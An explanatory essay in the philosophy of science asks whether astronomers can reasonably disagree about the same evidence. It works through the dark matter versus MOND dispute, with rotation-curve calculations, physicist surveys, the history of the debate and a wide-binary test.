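# Can scientists reasonably disagree about the same evidence? Background assumptions, dark matter and modified gravity

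## The question and the dispute over dark matter

Scientists sometimes study the same observations and reach opposite conclusions. One question in the epistemology of science, the branch of philosophy that studies when scientific beliefs are justified, is whether both sides of such a disagreement can be reasonable. Astronomers have long had a disagreement of this kind. Stars and gas in galaxies, and whole galaxies in clusters, move as if far more mass were pulling on them than telescopes can detect. Most astronomers conclude that the universe contains a great deal of unseen "dark matter". A minority conclude that much or all of the extra mass does not exist, and that the laws of motion or gravity need changing. Both camps include competent people who know the data well.

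In October 2026 the two camps interpreted the same observations in opposite ways. DF2, DF4 and DF9 are three faint, unusually diffuse galaxies about 65 million light-years away, whose internal motions suggest that they contain little dark matter. Quanta Magazine's *Triplet of 'Ghostly' Galaxies Hints at What Dark Matter Is — and Isn't* (2026) reported the idea that an ancient collision left them without it, and presented the trio as a problem for alternative theories of gravity. The reasoning is that a collision could remove dark matter from a galaxy, but if the effects attributed to dark matter came from a law of gravity, they would remain after the collision. A day later the astronomer Stacy McGaugh, a leading advocate of modified gravity, disputed this on a personal blog, Triton Station. *Ghostly galaxies in the news* (2026) raises the possibility that a neighbour's tidal pull has knocked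 the galaxies out of equilibrium, which would make their internal speeds a poor guide to their mass. Neither side needed to dispute the measured speeds.

### Evidence, credence and background assumptions

A person's evidence on a question is the relevant observations and other information they have. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Background assumptions are what a scientist brings to the observations that limit the conclusions they can draw. They include accepted theories, the scientist's initial credences, the further premises a theory needs to predict anything observable, and the weight the scientist gives to virtues such as simplicity and scope.

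Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to a claim, whether that is belief, disbelief, suspended judgement or some exact credence. Permissivism is the denial of Uniqueness, the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational attitude. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, introduces the issue with a jury whose members have sat through the same complicated trial. If Uniqueness is true, jurors with the same evidence and different opinions cannot all be rational. Philosophers have argued over Uniqueness since a 2005 paper by Roger White. Smith points out that a permissivist can accept that many bodies of evidence allow only one rational attitude. So even a convinced permissivist would have to look at the astronomy before calling the dispute over dark matter reasonable.

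### The mass discrepancy

Astronomers cannot put a galaxy on a scale. They measure how fast something orbits within it and work out how much mass would hold that thing in its orbit. A body moving at speed v around a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. Newton's law makes the gravitational acceleration produced by an enclosed mass M equal to GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Setting the two equal gives

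v² = GM/r

Once r is large enough to enclose nearly all the matter, M stops growing, and the speed should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance, so an object four times as far out should move half as fast. The planets follow this rule. Neptune is thirty times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and it moves at less than a fifth of the Earth's speed.

Spiral galaxies do not follow it. Their cold hydrogen gas extends well beyond the visible disk and emits radio waves at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. The Doppler shift of those waves reveals how fast the gas is moving, and a plot of its speed against distance from the centre is the galaxy's rotation curve. Antoniou (2025), in *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?*, recounts that radio astronomers in the early 1970s found curves that rose steeply and then stayed level, and that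 Vera Rubin and colleagues published optical measurements of 21 spirals in 1980, all with flat rotation curves. According to Famaey and McGaugh (2011), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)*, the curves stay flat to the largest distances observed, far past the point where the visible matter runs out and speeds should have started to fall.

The mismatch also appears on larger scales. Clusters of galaxies contain hot gas that emits X-rays. According to Famaey and McGaugh, holding that gas in place at its observed temperature requires dark matter weighing about eight times as much as the gas. The speeds of the galaxies in clusters and the bending of light around them imply similar amounts. The mismatch also appears in the growth of structure. The early universe was smooth to about one part in 100,000, and its slight unevenness had to grow by a factor of roughly 100,000 to produce today's galaxies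 and voids. With ordinary matter alone, gravity could have increased it by a factor of only about 100.

All these inferences rest on background assumptions. Milgrom (1983), in *A Modification of the Newtonian Dynamics as a Possible Alternative*, observed that every such estimate of mass for galaxies and clusters assumes that the force is gravity, that gravity depends in the usual way on the masses involved and their positions, and that Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) holds. Astronomers also assume that shifted spectral lines measure velocity correctly, and that the system is isolated and bound together. If DF2 and its neighbours are disturbed galaxies, an assumption of that last kind may fail for them. Milgrom granted that laboratory and solar-system experiments very strongly support the first three assumptions. But the sizes, masses and accelerations of galaxies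 differ by many orders of magnitude from those in the experiments, so a departure from the familiar laws could have escaped notice.

The data show that the known laws, applied to the matter astronomers can see, predict the wrong motions. Famaey and McGaugh set out the possible explanations as unseen mass, a failure of the known dynamics, or both. "Mass discrepancy" is therefore a better name for the observations than the older "missing mass", which assumes the first explanation.

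### The dark matter hypothesis and ΛCDM

Someone who trusts the known laws will assume there is more mass. If a large, diffuse halo of unseen matter surrounds the galaxy, and the total mass within radius r grows in proportion to r, the r in the denominator of Newton's formula cancels and the speed is the same at every distance. This requires the density of the unseen matter to fall off as 1/r².

That argument does not show what the halo is made of, and dim stars would be enough to explain it. The case for something other than ordinary matter comes from cosmology. The abundances of deuterium, helium and lithium left over from the first minutes after the Big Bang limit ordinary ("baryonic") matter to less than 5 percent of the critical density, which is the density that would make space flat. Famaey and McGaugh report that estimates of all gravitating matter have for decades been between a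 quarter and a third of the critical density. If both figures are right, most matter is not made of atoms.

ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, incorporates this conclusion. It combines general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with two unseen components, the cosmological constant and cold dark matter. The cosmological constant, written Λ, is a form of dark energy that stays constant as the universe expands. Cold dark matter exerts no pressure and was already moving much slower than light when structure began to form, so it could clump early and then draw in ordinary matter. Together they make up about 95 percent of the universe's energy, according to *Cosmological consequences of a dynamical dark matter in the light of DESI* (2026); Antoniou puts the shares at about 69 percent dark energy and 27 percent dark matter. The densities in *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025), which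 combines maps of the cosmic microwave background with other surveys, work out to 5.2 times as much cold dark matter as ordinary matter.

Recent maps of the galaxy distribution have led some cosmologists who use the model to doubt that dark energy is constant. Their doubt mainly concerns Λ, though *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) includes non-standard dark matter among the possible explanations.

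ΛCDM also restricts the shape of a halo, so the hypothesis is less flexible than simply adding mass until the curve fits. In simulations that contain only dark matter, a halo's density falls roughly as 1/r near the centre and as 1/r³ far out. A flat rotation curve needs the density to fall as 1/r², which happens only in between, so the curve should not stay flat indefinitely. Visible matter also still contributes to the speed in the flat region, so the halo's mass has to be distributed in such a way that the two contributions combine to give a constant speed. Famaey and Durakovic (2024), in an encyclopedia chapter on the alternative to dark matter, describe this arrangement as a conspiracy between halo and galaxy.

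### Milgrom's alternative

Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND, began with the 1983 paper in which Milgrom listed those assumptions. It leaves the visible matter as it is and changes the law. Milgrom proposed a new constant of nature, a0, with the dimensions of an acceleration. Where the acceleration that Newton's theory gives, gN, is much larger than a0, Newton's theory holds. Where gN is much smaller, the true acceleration g is

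g = √(a0 gN)

Milgrom first estimated the constant at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Duerr and Wolf (2023) report in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* that the value that now fits best is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A body with that acceleration would need a year to gain 4 millimetres per second. The Earth's acceleration towards the Sun is some 50 million times greater, so astronomers could track the planets for centuries without detecting the effect, if it exists.

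Flat rotation curves follow in two lines. Putting GM/r² for gN turns the rule into g = √(GMa0)/r. Setting this equal to v²/r, the acceleration of a circular orbit, makes r drop out:

v⁴ = GMa0

Far from the centre, then, the speed depends only on the mass of visible matter, not on distance. Doubling that mass raises the speed by 19 percent. Famaey and Durakovic stress that the same constant sets both where the departure from Newton's law begins and how fast a galaxy of a given mass must rotate. An advocate cannot adjust one without changing the other.

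The rule lacks a derivation. Milgrom called the original equation an effective working formula and said it was not a theory. The rule covers accelerations far above and far below a0. Near a0, astronomers join the two cases with an "interpolating function" whose shape they infer from data.

### One galaxy, worked out both ways

A large spiral galaxy might have 6 × 10¹⁰ times the mass of the Sun in stars and gas, with some gas orbiting 30 kiloparsecs, or just under 100,000 light-years, from its centre. A simple calculation treats all the visible matter as a point at the centre. Real galaxies are extended, and Triton Station's *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (2026) notes that an exact treatment requires a numerical solution. But Famaey and Durakovic confirm that the full discrepancy remains when astronomers account for the disk's true shape.

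Newton's formula gives a speed of about 93 kilometres per second. The Newtonian acceleration at that distance is 9.3 × 10⁻¹² metres per second squared, about a thirteenth of a0, so the low-acceleration rule should hold fairly well. It gives about 176 kilometres per second. (One interpolating function that fits galaxies well would make it about 188 at this distance, sinking towards 176 farther out.)

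Dark matter can also explain a speed of 176 kilometres per second. Newton's formula gives that speed if the mass within 30 kiloparsecs is 2.2 × 10¹¹ solar masses, of which about 1.6 × 10¹¹ would be unseen. Farther from the centre, the halo has to supply more mass.

| Distance from centre (kiloparsecs) | Speed from Newton, visible matter only (km/s) | Speed from MOND's low-acceleration rule (km/s) | Unseen mass that gives Newton the MOND speed (solar masses) |
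|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93 | 176 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 60 | 66 | 176 | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 120 | 46 | 176 | 8.0 × 10¹¹ |

An observer who measured 176 kilometres per second at all three distances could not tell from those speeds alone whether the gas was responding to a halo or to a different law. A different speed could distinguish the two hypotheses. If the gas at 30 kiloparsecs moved at 150 kilometres per second, a smaller halo, of about 1.0 × 10¹¹ solar masses, would account for it. MOND's low-acceleration rule would need the visible mass to be only 3.2 × 10¹⁰ solar masses, roughly half the original estimate. If astronomers could exclude both an error that large in the estimate and any disturbance from neighbouring galaxies, MOND would have failed for this galaxy.

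Famaey and McGaugh turn this difference into a test across many galaxies. If the law of gravity is wrong, a single corrected law should fit every galaxy from its visible matter alone. If dark matter is responsible, its halos should vary with each galaxy's history and surroundings, and should not mimic a universal law. MOND does well on this test. Duerr and Wolf, whose overall verdict on MOND is harsh, call it predictively superior to the standard model on the scale of galaxies. The standard model does better in clusters of galaxies. Famaey and Durakovic report that, even with MOND's stronger gravity, the motions in clusters require about as much unseen mass as observed mass. Cooper, who interviewed astronomers from both camps for *Physics World* in 2025, quotes McGaugh as saying that each approach explains some observations better, and "it's how you weigh those different baskets". The weight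 a scientist gives each set of observations is also a background assumption.

### More than two options

"Modified gravity" is a broader term than MOND. Some physicists alter general relativity to avoid the need for dark energy, and their proposals, such as the f(R) and scalar-tensor theories that Antoniou discusses, may have nothing to do with galaxy rotation. *The effect of the environment-dependent stellar initial mass function* (2025) mentions Erik Verlinde's proposal that gravity emerges from the information content of spacetime. MOND is a rule that physicists have tried to build into several theories. One of them, TeVeS, failed in its original form when astronomers found in 2017 that gravitational waves travel at very nearly the speed of light. A successor, the Aether-Scalar-Tensor theory, passes that test and can reproduce the main pattern in the cosmic microwave background. MOND need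 not be a change to gravity. The same v⁴ = GMa0 follows if gravity stays Newtonian and a body's resistance to acceleration weakens when the acceleration is small, which is how Milgrom first arrived at the idea.

Some proposals combine dark matter and MOND. In one, dark matter turns into a superfluid in the inner parts of galaxies, where it produces a MOND-like force, and behaves like ordinary cold dark matter farther out. Duerr and Wolf set such proposals aside as "ugly solutions", a label they borrow, but allow that one could turn out to be right. Famaey and McGaugh call a combination of unseen mass and new dynamics the most plausible option before one looks at the details. Since dark matter and MOND could both be true or both be false, a scientist's credences in them need not add up to 1, and evidence against one is not automatically evidence for the other.

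### The order of the checks

To judge whether this disagreement is reasonable, one should first establish what each side believes and what it is only working on, because people who pursue different hypotheses may not disagree at all. The next question is whether the two sides have the same evidence. If they do, one can calculate how much their background assumptions change the conclusion, decide whether the same evidence can permit two answers, and check whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether anyone changed any of them merely to save a theory. The last questions are whether more evidence would lead the sides to agree and what each scientist should do on learning that the other disagrees. The order matters because an early answer can make a later question pointless. For example, it would be a mistake to call someone's assumptions unreasonable if the disagreement came from differences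 in the data each side had seen.

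## Establish what each side believes and what it only pursues

An astronomer who says that dark matter exists may not disagree with one who has spent ten years working on MOND. The first has stated a belief, but the second has only chosen what to work on, and could have done so while thinking that MOND is probably false.

A scientist can take at least four attitudes to a hypothesis. Full belief means regarding it as true, without serious doubt. Credence is a degree of confidence, which may be high or low. Acceptance for working purposes means using the hypothesis as a premise, whether or not one thinks it strictly true. Engineers accept Newton's laws this way when they plan a satellite's orbit, though they know general relativity is more accurate. Pursuit means developing or testing the hypothesis.

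If one scientist fully believes a hypothesis and another fully believes that it is false, one of them is wrong. If their credences are 0.6 and 0.9, they differ in confidence, but both think the hypothesis is more likely true than false. Someone who accepts ΛCDM to run a simulation need not be in conflict with someone who pursues MOND, and one person could do both. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, traces some of the confusion to the phrase "theory choice", which can mean several things. Even "accepting" a theory is ambiguous, since scientific realists may take it to involve believing that the theory is at least approximately true, while some anti-realists deny that it does.

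In *Do Physicists Have Faith?* (2026), the cosmologist Niayesh Afshordi draws a similar distinction between people. An explorer may spend years on an unconfirmed idea while staying clear about what would count against it. A believer has substantial confidence in the idea despite incomplete evidence, which Afshordi does not consider automatically irrational. A dogmatist adjusts the idea after each disappointing result and stays just as confident. Explorers and believers can be hard to tell apart from their publications, since both write papers developing the same theory, so one has to ask them how likely they think the theory is to be true.

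### Why work on something that is probably false?

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in lecture slides on scientific frameworks, explains that Laudan tied acceptance to a theory's overall power to solve problems now, not to how fast that power is growing. A scientist could therefore accept the mainstream theory and still rationally work on a marginal one that is making very rapid progress.

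Wolf and Duerr (2024), in *Promising Stabs in the Dark*, consider an idea worth pursuing if the expected gain in knowledge outweighs the resources it is expected to take, mainly researchers' time. They take this approach from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The gain depends on how likely the idea is to be true, but also on how much its success would explain and on useful by-products such as new methods of calculation.

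An invented case shows how this can favour an unlikely hypothesis. An astronomer has a credence of 0.05 in a modified law of gravity and 0.95 in dark matter, treats the two as exclusive for simplicity, and has one year to spend. A decisive result for either would be worth 100 units. Few people are working on the modified law, so if it is true, the astronomer has a 10 percent chance of finding such a result within the year. Thousands are already working on dark matter, and if it exists, one more person raises the chance of a decisive result by only 0.2 percentage points. The expected values are

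modified gravity: 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.5

dark matter: 0.95 × 0.002 × 100 = 0.19

The astronomer's year is worth more than twice as much if spent on modified gravity, even though that hypothesis is probably false. With these figures, modified gravity remains the better choice until the astronomer's credence in it falls to about 2 percent. A colleague with the same credences but less suitable skills, and so only a 3 percent chance of success with the modified law, would do better to work on dark matter (0.15 for modified gravity against 0.19 for dark matter). The two could then spend their careers working on rival hypotheses while agreeing about how likely each one is.

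Wolf and Duerr, the philosophers who judged MOND harshly in 2023, argue that no approach to dark energy is clearly the most worth pursuing. They are reluctant to say the same about dark matter, because they think several independent lines of evidence and its fit with the rest of physics already give enough support for its existence. That reason is incomplete by their own model. Strong evidence for dark matter lowers the expected benefit of working on MOND, but the astronomer in the example thought dark matter 95 percent likely and still had good reason to work on the alternative.

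### What the two camps say they believe

Some of the conflict over dark matter is a disagreement in belief, because MOND's leading advocates believe the theory as well as pursue it. Milgrom (2019), in *MOND vs. dark matter in light of historical parallels*, writes openly as an advocate and presents MOND as the view that the dark matter of the standard model does not exist. Someone confident in cold dark matter cannot agree with that.

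Other supporters are harder to classify. The astronomer Robert Sanders took up MOND in 1985 after seeing high-quality rotation curves. In *A historical perspective on Modified Newtonian Dynamics* (2014), he recalls that MOND's success with such curves was convincing evidence of "something fundamentally correct" in it. That belief is weaker than the belief that there is no dark matter. Sanders has even proposed a version of MOND that includes dark matter, made of very light particles that do not gather on the scale of galaxies. An astronomer who thinks that most of the universe's matter is dark could disagree with him about galaxies while agreeing that some unseen matter exists.

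### What surveys show

Larger groups of physicists gave their opinions in two recent surveys. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 responses to a questionnaire that the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* posted online from July to September 2025. One question asked for the most likely explanation of galaxies' rotation rates and related observations. For *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025) put a similar question to people attending a conference on black holes in August 2024. Of 151 participants, 85 returned the form, and 70 of those gave a single answer to this question.

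| Answer | Big Mysteries Survey (%) | Copenhagen survey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-mass dark matter particles, such as axions | 17.4 | 11 |
| High-mass dark matter particles, such as WIMPs | 10.0 | 4 |
| Primordial black holes | 5.4 | 17 |
| A hybrid of the listed options | 20.6 | 31 |
| Modified gravity, such as MOND | 11.5 | 1 |
| Effects of quantum gravity | 10.1 | 4 |
| Other | 9.8 | 14 |
| No opinion | 15.1 | 16 |

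(WIMPs are weakly interacting massive particles, for many years the favourite candidate. Primordial black holes would have formed in the early universe, before there were stars.)

Afshordi and colleagues add up the first four rows and conclude that 53.4 percent chose some form of dark matter. But a "hybrid" could include modified gravity, so some respondents who chose that option may have had a mixture of dark matter and MOND in mind. Without the hybrids, the total is about 33 percent. Leaving out respondents with no opinion instead raises the four-row total to about 63 percent in the larger survey, compared with 76 percent in Copenhagen.

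The question was which candidate is most likely, so the answers don't show how probable respondents thought each one was. A physicist who gave 30 percent to light particles, 30 percent to heavy particles, 35 percent to MOND and 5 percent to everything else would tick MOND while thinking dark matter considerably more probable. Another might be certain that dark matter exists, have no idea what it is made of, and tick "no opinion". Neither survey asked respondents what they were working on.

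The larger survey was also open to anyone who came across it, and Afshordi and colleagues warn against treating it as a precise estimate of what physicists in general think. Their margins of error, about 0.8 percentage points for MOND, cover only random variation in the counts and don't account for the possibility that people with unusual opinions were keener to respond. In the Copenhagen survey, the 1 percent for modified gravity was a single person, and Chen and colleagues suspect that more respondents chose primordial black holes because the survey was held at a black hole conference.

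The small sample in Copenhagen probably does not fully explain the gap between 1 percent and 11.5 percent. If the 70 people there had been a random sample from a population in which 11.5 percent favoured modified gravity, about eight of them would be expected to choose it, and the chance of one or none doing so would have been roughly 1 in 500. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of physicist, and they also worded the question differently. The Copenhagen question was about "the apparent dark matter in the universe", while the later one mentioned both dark matter and changes to the laws of gravity. The difference therefore does not show that support for MOND surged in a single year.

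The survey is more informative about which opinions go together. Of the 192 respondents who chose modified gravity for galaxies, 85 also chose it to explain the universe's accelerating expansion. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 25 would have done so. Of the 168 who attributed the galaxy observations to quantum gravity, 96 also gave a quantum-gravity answer for the acceleration. About 21 would be expected by chance.

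One natural explanation is that the same background assumption about general relativity influences answers to both questions, even though the observations behind them are very different. A physicist who already suspects that the theory is incomplete will find a change to gravity more plausible in both cases, while one who trusts it will look for unseen ingredients. If so, part of the disagreement about galaxies comes from views physicists held before they looked at rotation curves.

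The correlations cannot establish this. The astrophysicist Brian Keating saw "intellectual denominations" in them, but Phil Halper, who co-wrote the survey, objected that a pattern does not reveal its cause. Afshordi lists other possible causes, including logical links between the theories, common training and professional networks. There is also at least one physical reason to connect the two questions. Milgrom's constant a0 is close to a sixth of the product of the speed of light and the universe's present expansion rate, and Sanders thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence. A supporter of MOND who expects a link between galaxies and cosmic expansion might give both answers for that reason. In any case, 107 of the 192 did not give both answers.

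### How dark matter became the main line of research

Far more researchers have worked on dark matter than on MOND since the 1980s. Antoniou attributes this to three features that made dark matter more attractive to pursue: it could solve more problems, it fitted established theories better, and physicists could test it independently.

Dark matter could help with problems well beyond rotation curves. In early computer simulations, spinning disks of stars were unstable. The stars moved from nearly circular orbits to long, stretched ones, unlike the stars in the Milky Way. In 1973 Jeremiah Ostriker and James Peebles showed that a massive halo would stabilize the disk. They imagined a halo of faint ordinary stars, but a new kind of particle would work as well and could also help explain how galaxies formed. In the early universe, the pressure of light kept ordinary matter from collapsing into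 clumps for some 300,000 years. Matter that didn't interact with light could start sooner. Many cosmologists also hoped that the universe contained enough matter to be closed, or at least flat, and dark matter might make up the shortfall. Milgrom's proposal at first addressed only rotation curves and the missing mass in clusters. Milgrom took another six years to explain stable disks, and in the 1980s the proposal still could not explain how galaxies formed.

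Dark matter also required no change to general relativity, which had just passed two decades of experimental tests. Supersymmetry, then a promising extension of particle physics, supplied a candidate dark matter particle. MOND's first formula, by contrast, violated conservation of momentum, so a pair of stars orbiting each other might have accelerated with nothing pushing them.

Milgrom tried two other journals without success before the *Astrophysical Journal* published his idea in 1983. One referee, whose report Sanders quotes, complained that Milgrom was sacrificing well-tested principles to explain observations that astronomers did not yet understand well. The referee called such speculations "fun around the coffee table" but did not want to see them in print until someone had developed them much further. Milgrom replied that Niels Bohr's early model of the atom had also been a set of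 assumptions that answered very few questions, and that it took many physicists 13 years to get from there to Schrödinger's equation.

Milgrom and the referee were partly arguing about different attitudes, belief and pursuit. The referee had a good reason to think MOND was unlikely to be true, but a weaker reason to keep it out of the journals, since other physicists could hardly develop an idea they had never read. Milgrom's example shows that an incomplete idea can be worth pursuing, but not that MOND was probably true.

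The astronomers Edwin Salpeter and Scott Tremaine did not support MOND, but they thought it was a legitimate line of research that deserved publication. They also found a serious problem with it. Loose star clusters in the Milky Way have internal accelerations below a0, yet show no missing mass. Their criticism led Milgrom to realise that, under MOND, the galaxy's pull on a cluster affects how the stars move inside it. In 1984 Milgrom and the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published a version of MOND that conserved momentum, though its relativistic extension allowed waves to travel faster than light.

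Testability also favoured dark matter. By this Antoniou means that a theory can be tested on observations of a different kind from those that prompted it. By 1983 physicists were proposing experiments to detect axions, whereas Milgrom admitted he had no feasible laboratory test to suggest. MOND did make risky predictions, for instance that very faint, diffuse galaxies would show large mass discrepancies, but these concerned the motions of galaxies, the same kind of observation that had prompted the theory.

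Antoniou offers this history as a plausible reconstruction. Some parts of it have better evidence than others. Peebles wrote in 1984 that the range of observations dark matter might explain was a motive for studying it, and the referee's report shows concern about established theory. It is more of an inference that the prospect of independent tests swayed people. MOND's supporters put more weight on social causes. Milgrom mainly blames an entrenched rival that claimed to explain the same observations, and Sanders adds competition for jobs and grants, and astronomers' reluctance to change old laws. These accounts are compatible, because a field can choose a hypothesis for good reasons and then become slow to reconsider it.

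A simple dislike of changing gravity cannot be the whole explanation, because physicists later behaved differently over dark energy. Antoniou reports that after observers found in 1998 that the universe's expansion was accelerating, physicists put roughly equal effort into new forms of matter and new theories of gravity. One side of Einstein's equations describes the curvature of spacetime, and the other describes the matter and energy in it. A theorist can produce the acceleration by changing either side, and can rewrite one kind of change as the other. Physicists had also developed several of the modified theories before 1998 for other purposes, whereas MOND's supporters had to start from the motions of galaxies and work up to a full theory of gravity. The Copenhagen answers fit this contrast, since 17 percent chose modified gravity for the acceleration and 1 percent chose it for dark matter,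 but the larger survey's figures of 13.0 and 11.5 percent do not fit it.

### Were these also reasons to believe in dark matter?

A hypothesis's ability to solve many problems can be evidence for it, but in the early 1980s much of what dark matter was expected to solve remained unsolved. One of the problems, finding enough matter to close the universe, was also partly imaginary. Ostriker and two colleagues conceded in 1974 that the preference for a closed universe rested on "essentially nonexperimental reasons". All the matter in the universe, including dark matter, falls well short even of what a flat universe would need. The hope of closing the universe encouraged research on dark matter but didn't make dark matter more likely to exist.

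Agreement with general relativity was a better reason to believe in dark matter. Evidence for that theory also gives some support to hypotheses that leave it intact, though less at the very low accelerations where nobody had tested it. Theorists save work by adding dark matter without rewriting their equations, but that doesn't make it more likely to exist. The match with supersymmetry is now a much weaker reason, because experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have found no sign of supersymmetric particles.

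Being able to build a detector to test a hypothesis is no reason to believe it. Only the results can change its probability, and searches have so far found no dark matter particle.

Antoniou likewise concludes that most physicists came to accept dark matter chiefly because of later measurements of the cosmic microwave background and of a pair of colliding galaxy clusters, not for the reasons that first made it attractive. Some still consider it an open question whether those measurements are enough without a detected particle. Physicists who chose to work on dark matter in the 1980s were judging its prospects, so the case for believing in it today has to come from the later evidence, not from how many of them there were.

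## Check whether both sides have the same evidence

People who reach opposite conclusions from different evidence may both be reasoning well, and they can often end the disagreement by sharing their evidence. Astronomers publish their observations, so supporters of dark matter and of MOND have access to the same ones. Whether that means they have the same evidence depends on what counts as evidence.

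### From data to evidence

The European Space Agency's Gaia satellite spent ten and a half years measuring the positions of stars. Its raw data are records of star images crossing its detectors. A European consortium turns these records into processed data, a catalogue of positions, distances and motions. CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026), an announcement from France's national research centre, reports that preparing the fourth catalogue took more than six years, for 66 months of observations. Astronomers then process the catalogue further by selecting some stars and discarding others whose measurements look unreliable. The data become evidence for a hypothesis only when someone argues that a pattern in the selected stars supports one law of gravity over another.

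Disagreement can enter at any of these stages. *Annotated bibliography* (Yetman 2023), a survey of the philosophy of astrophysics, describes a case from the search for WIMPs in which several groups' results seemed to contradict each other. The philosopher Robert Hudson argued in 2007 that the results clashed only because of certain assumptions made in processing the data.

The philosopher Helen Longino argued more generally, in a 1979 paper and in the book *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), that data become evidence for a hypothesis only relative to background assumptions. A flat rotation curve is evidence of a dark halo if one assumes Newton's law, and evidence against Newton's law if one assumes that astronomers have already found nearly all the mass. Data still can't be evidence for just any hypothesis, because once the assumptions are fixed, it is a matter of fact whether the data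 support the hypothesis, and people can also criticise the assumptions.

The cosmic microwave background is another example. Physicists express the strength of a result in standard deviations (σ), and random error alone would produce a 5σ result less than once in a million tries. In *What we have here is a failure to communicate* (2023), McGaugh grants that fits to the microwave background require dark matter at nearly 100σ, but objects that the analysis assumes dark matter exists and does not consider other causes. On this view, the fit shows only that general relativity fails if all matter is of known kinds. McGaugh is right about the logic, but the measurements still count against any rival theory that cannot reproduce them. McGaugh concedes that MOND alone cannot, because it is not a relativistic theory.

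McGaugh also thinks that some scientists don't know all the evidence. In McGaugh's experience, physicists who came to dark matter from particle physics knew the cosmology well but had "gaping holes" in their knowledge of how galaxies move. This is one participant's impression, but if it is accurate, better teaching would remove part of the disagreement. McGaugh designed a university course for that purpose.

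### The dark matter double bind

In 2003 the philosopher William Vanderburgh described a problem that better teaching cannot remove, which he called the "dark matter double bind". Astronomers need a law of gravity to work out a galaxy's mass from the motions inside it, but they need to know the mass to test the law in that galaxy. That is why the speed of 176 kilometres per second in the earlier example fitted both theories. Vanderburgh concluded that such motions give general relativity little support on the scale of galaxies and beyond.

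Starlight gives an independent estimate of only the visible mass. Together with a rotation curve, that estimate is enough to test MOND, but testing dark matter also requires the limits that ΛCDM places on halos.

A measurement can rely on theory and still be sound. Yetman reports that the philosopher Dudley Shapere argued that scientists can properly claim to observe the Sun's interior using neutrinos, since even ordinary observation involves inference. The problem in galaxies is that the measurement relies on the law being tested. To avoid this circularity, astronomers need a system that has accelerations near or below a0, has a mass they can measure without assuming anything about gravity at such accelerations, and cannot contain a significant amount of dark matter.

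### Do background assumptions count as evidence?

Longino's claim makes it harder to use the dark matter dispute in the argument over Uniqueness. If a scientist's background assumptions are part of their evidence, then supporters of MOND and of dark matter have different evidence even when they study the same rotation curve. Uniqueness limits only what a single body of evidence allows, so the two sides could reach different conclusions without violating it. But counting assumptions as evidence makes evidence too easy to acquire. Anyone who simply assumed that MOND was true would have MOND among their evidence, and could not be wrong to believe it.

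Suppose instead that background assumptions are not evidence. Scientists then need some justification for relying on them, or they could reach any conclusion they liked by choosing suitable assumptions. If the justification is further evidence, such as tests of gravity in the solar system, then evidence still determines which conclusion is justified, and one can ask whether both sides have that evidence. If the justification is something other than evidence, such as a reasonable preference for simple laws, two people with identical evidence may be entitled to different conclusions, which would make Uniqueness false.

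Defenders of Uniqueness can reply that people who seem to have the same evidence often do not. Jackson and LaFore note in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* that Roger White made this reply about juries. One juror may have noticed a witness hesitate, and another may have worked in a bank and know what an honest ledger looks like. These can be evidence even if the juror cannot put them into words. Astronomers differ in similar ways. McGaugh recalls seeing observations of faint galaxies match MOND's predictions after McGaugh's own prediction for them had failed. A cosmologist who has only read a sentence about this in a review may know less about how strict the test was.

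Permissivists answer that scientists could share everything of this kind and still disagree. Jackson and LaFore explain that many permissivists think evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to an epistemic standard. One person may care more about believing truths and another about avoiding errors, or they may weigh simplicity against explanatory power differently. Each person's standards may leave them only one rational option, but permissivists need to claim only that the evidence by itself leaves more than one. A defender of Uniqueness could count these standards as evidence too. But if every difference that leads to different conclusions counts as a difference in evidence, no example could show Uniqueness to be false, and it would give little guidance on how to reason.

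A better approach is to sort the assumptions by whether a scientist could support each one with observations that ought to persuade an opponent.

Both camps have the evidence that Newton's law works in the solar system, and both accept it. This check also covers most auxiliary hypotheses, such as how a star's brightness relates to its mass, or how many stars have an unseen companion. Observation can settle these questions, and if the two sides use different figures, at least one of them is wrong.

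The assumption that Newton's law still holds far below a0 is different, because how far to trust a law outside its tested range depends partly on a scientist's priors. Observations are even less able to settle how much weight to give different kinds of success. McGaugh calls predictions made in advance "the gold standard" of scientific method, while a cosmologist may care more about explaining many kinds of observation with one model. If any assumptions are a problem for Uniqueness, these are.

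This sorting does not remove every difficulty, because observations support an auxiliary hypothesis only given further assumptions, which may need support of their own. In practice, scientists can stop asking for support when they reach an assumption that both sides accept. Longino's own answer relied on open criticism within the scientific community.

### A test that avoids the double bind

Many stars orbit each other in pairs. In a wide binary, the two stars are thousands of astronomical units (AU) apart, where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At about 7,000 AU from a star like the Sun, the star's gravity has weakened to a0. Astronomers can estimate the masses of the two stars from their light, using a relation based on much closer pairs, where both camps accept Newton's law.

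If astronomers found the effect that MOND predicts, dark matter could not explain it. The usual estimate of dark matter's density near the Sun is about 0.01 solar masses per cubic parsec. At that density, a sphere with a radius of 10,000 AU would contain about five millionths of a solar mass, roughly 100,000 times too little to produce the effect.

Under MOND, the Galaxy's pull affects the motions of stars inside a wide binary, as it does inside a star cluster. Near the Sun, this limits the predicted increase in gravity to a factor of about 1.4, which raises orbital speeds by nearly 20 percent. For two stars with a total mass of 1.4 Suns on a circular orbit 10,000 AU apart, Newton's law gives a relative speed of 352 metres per second, and gravity 1.4 times stronger would raise it to 417.

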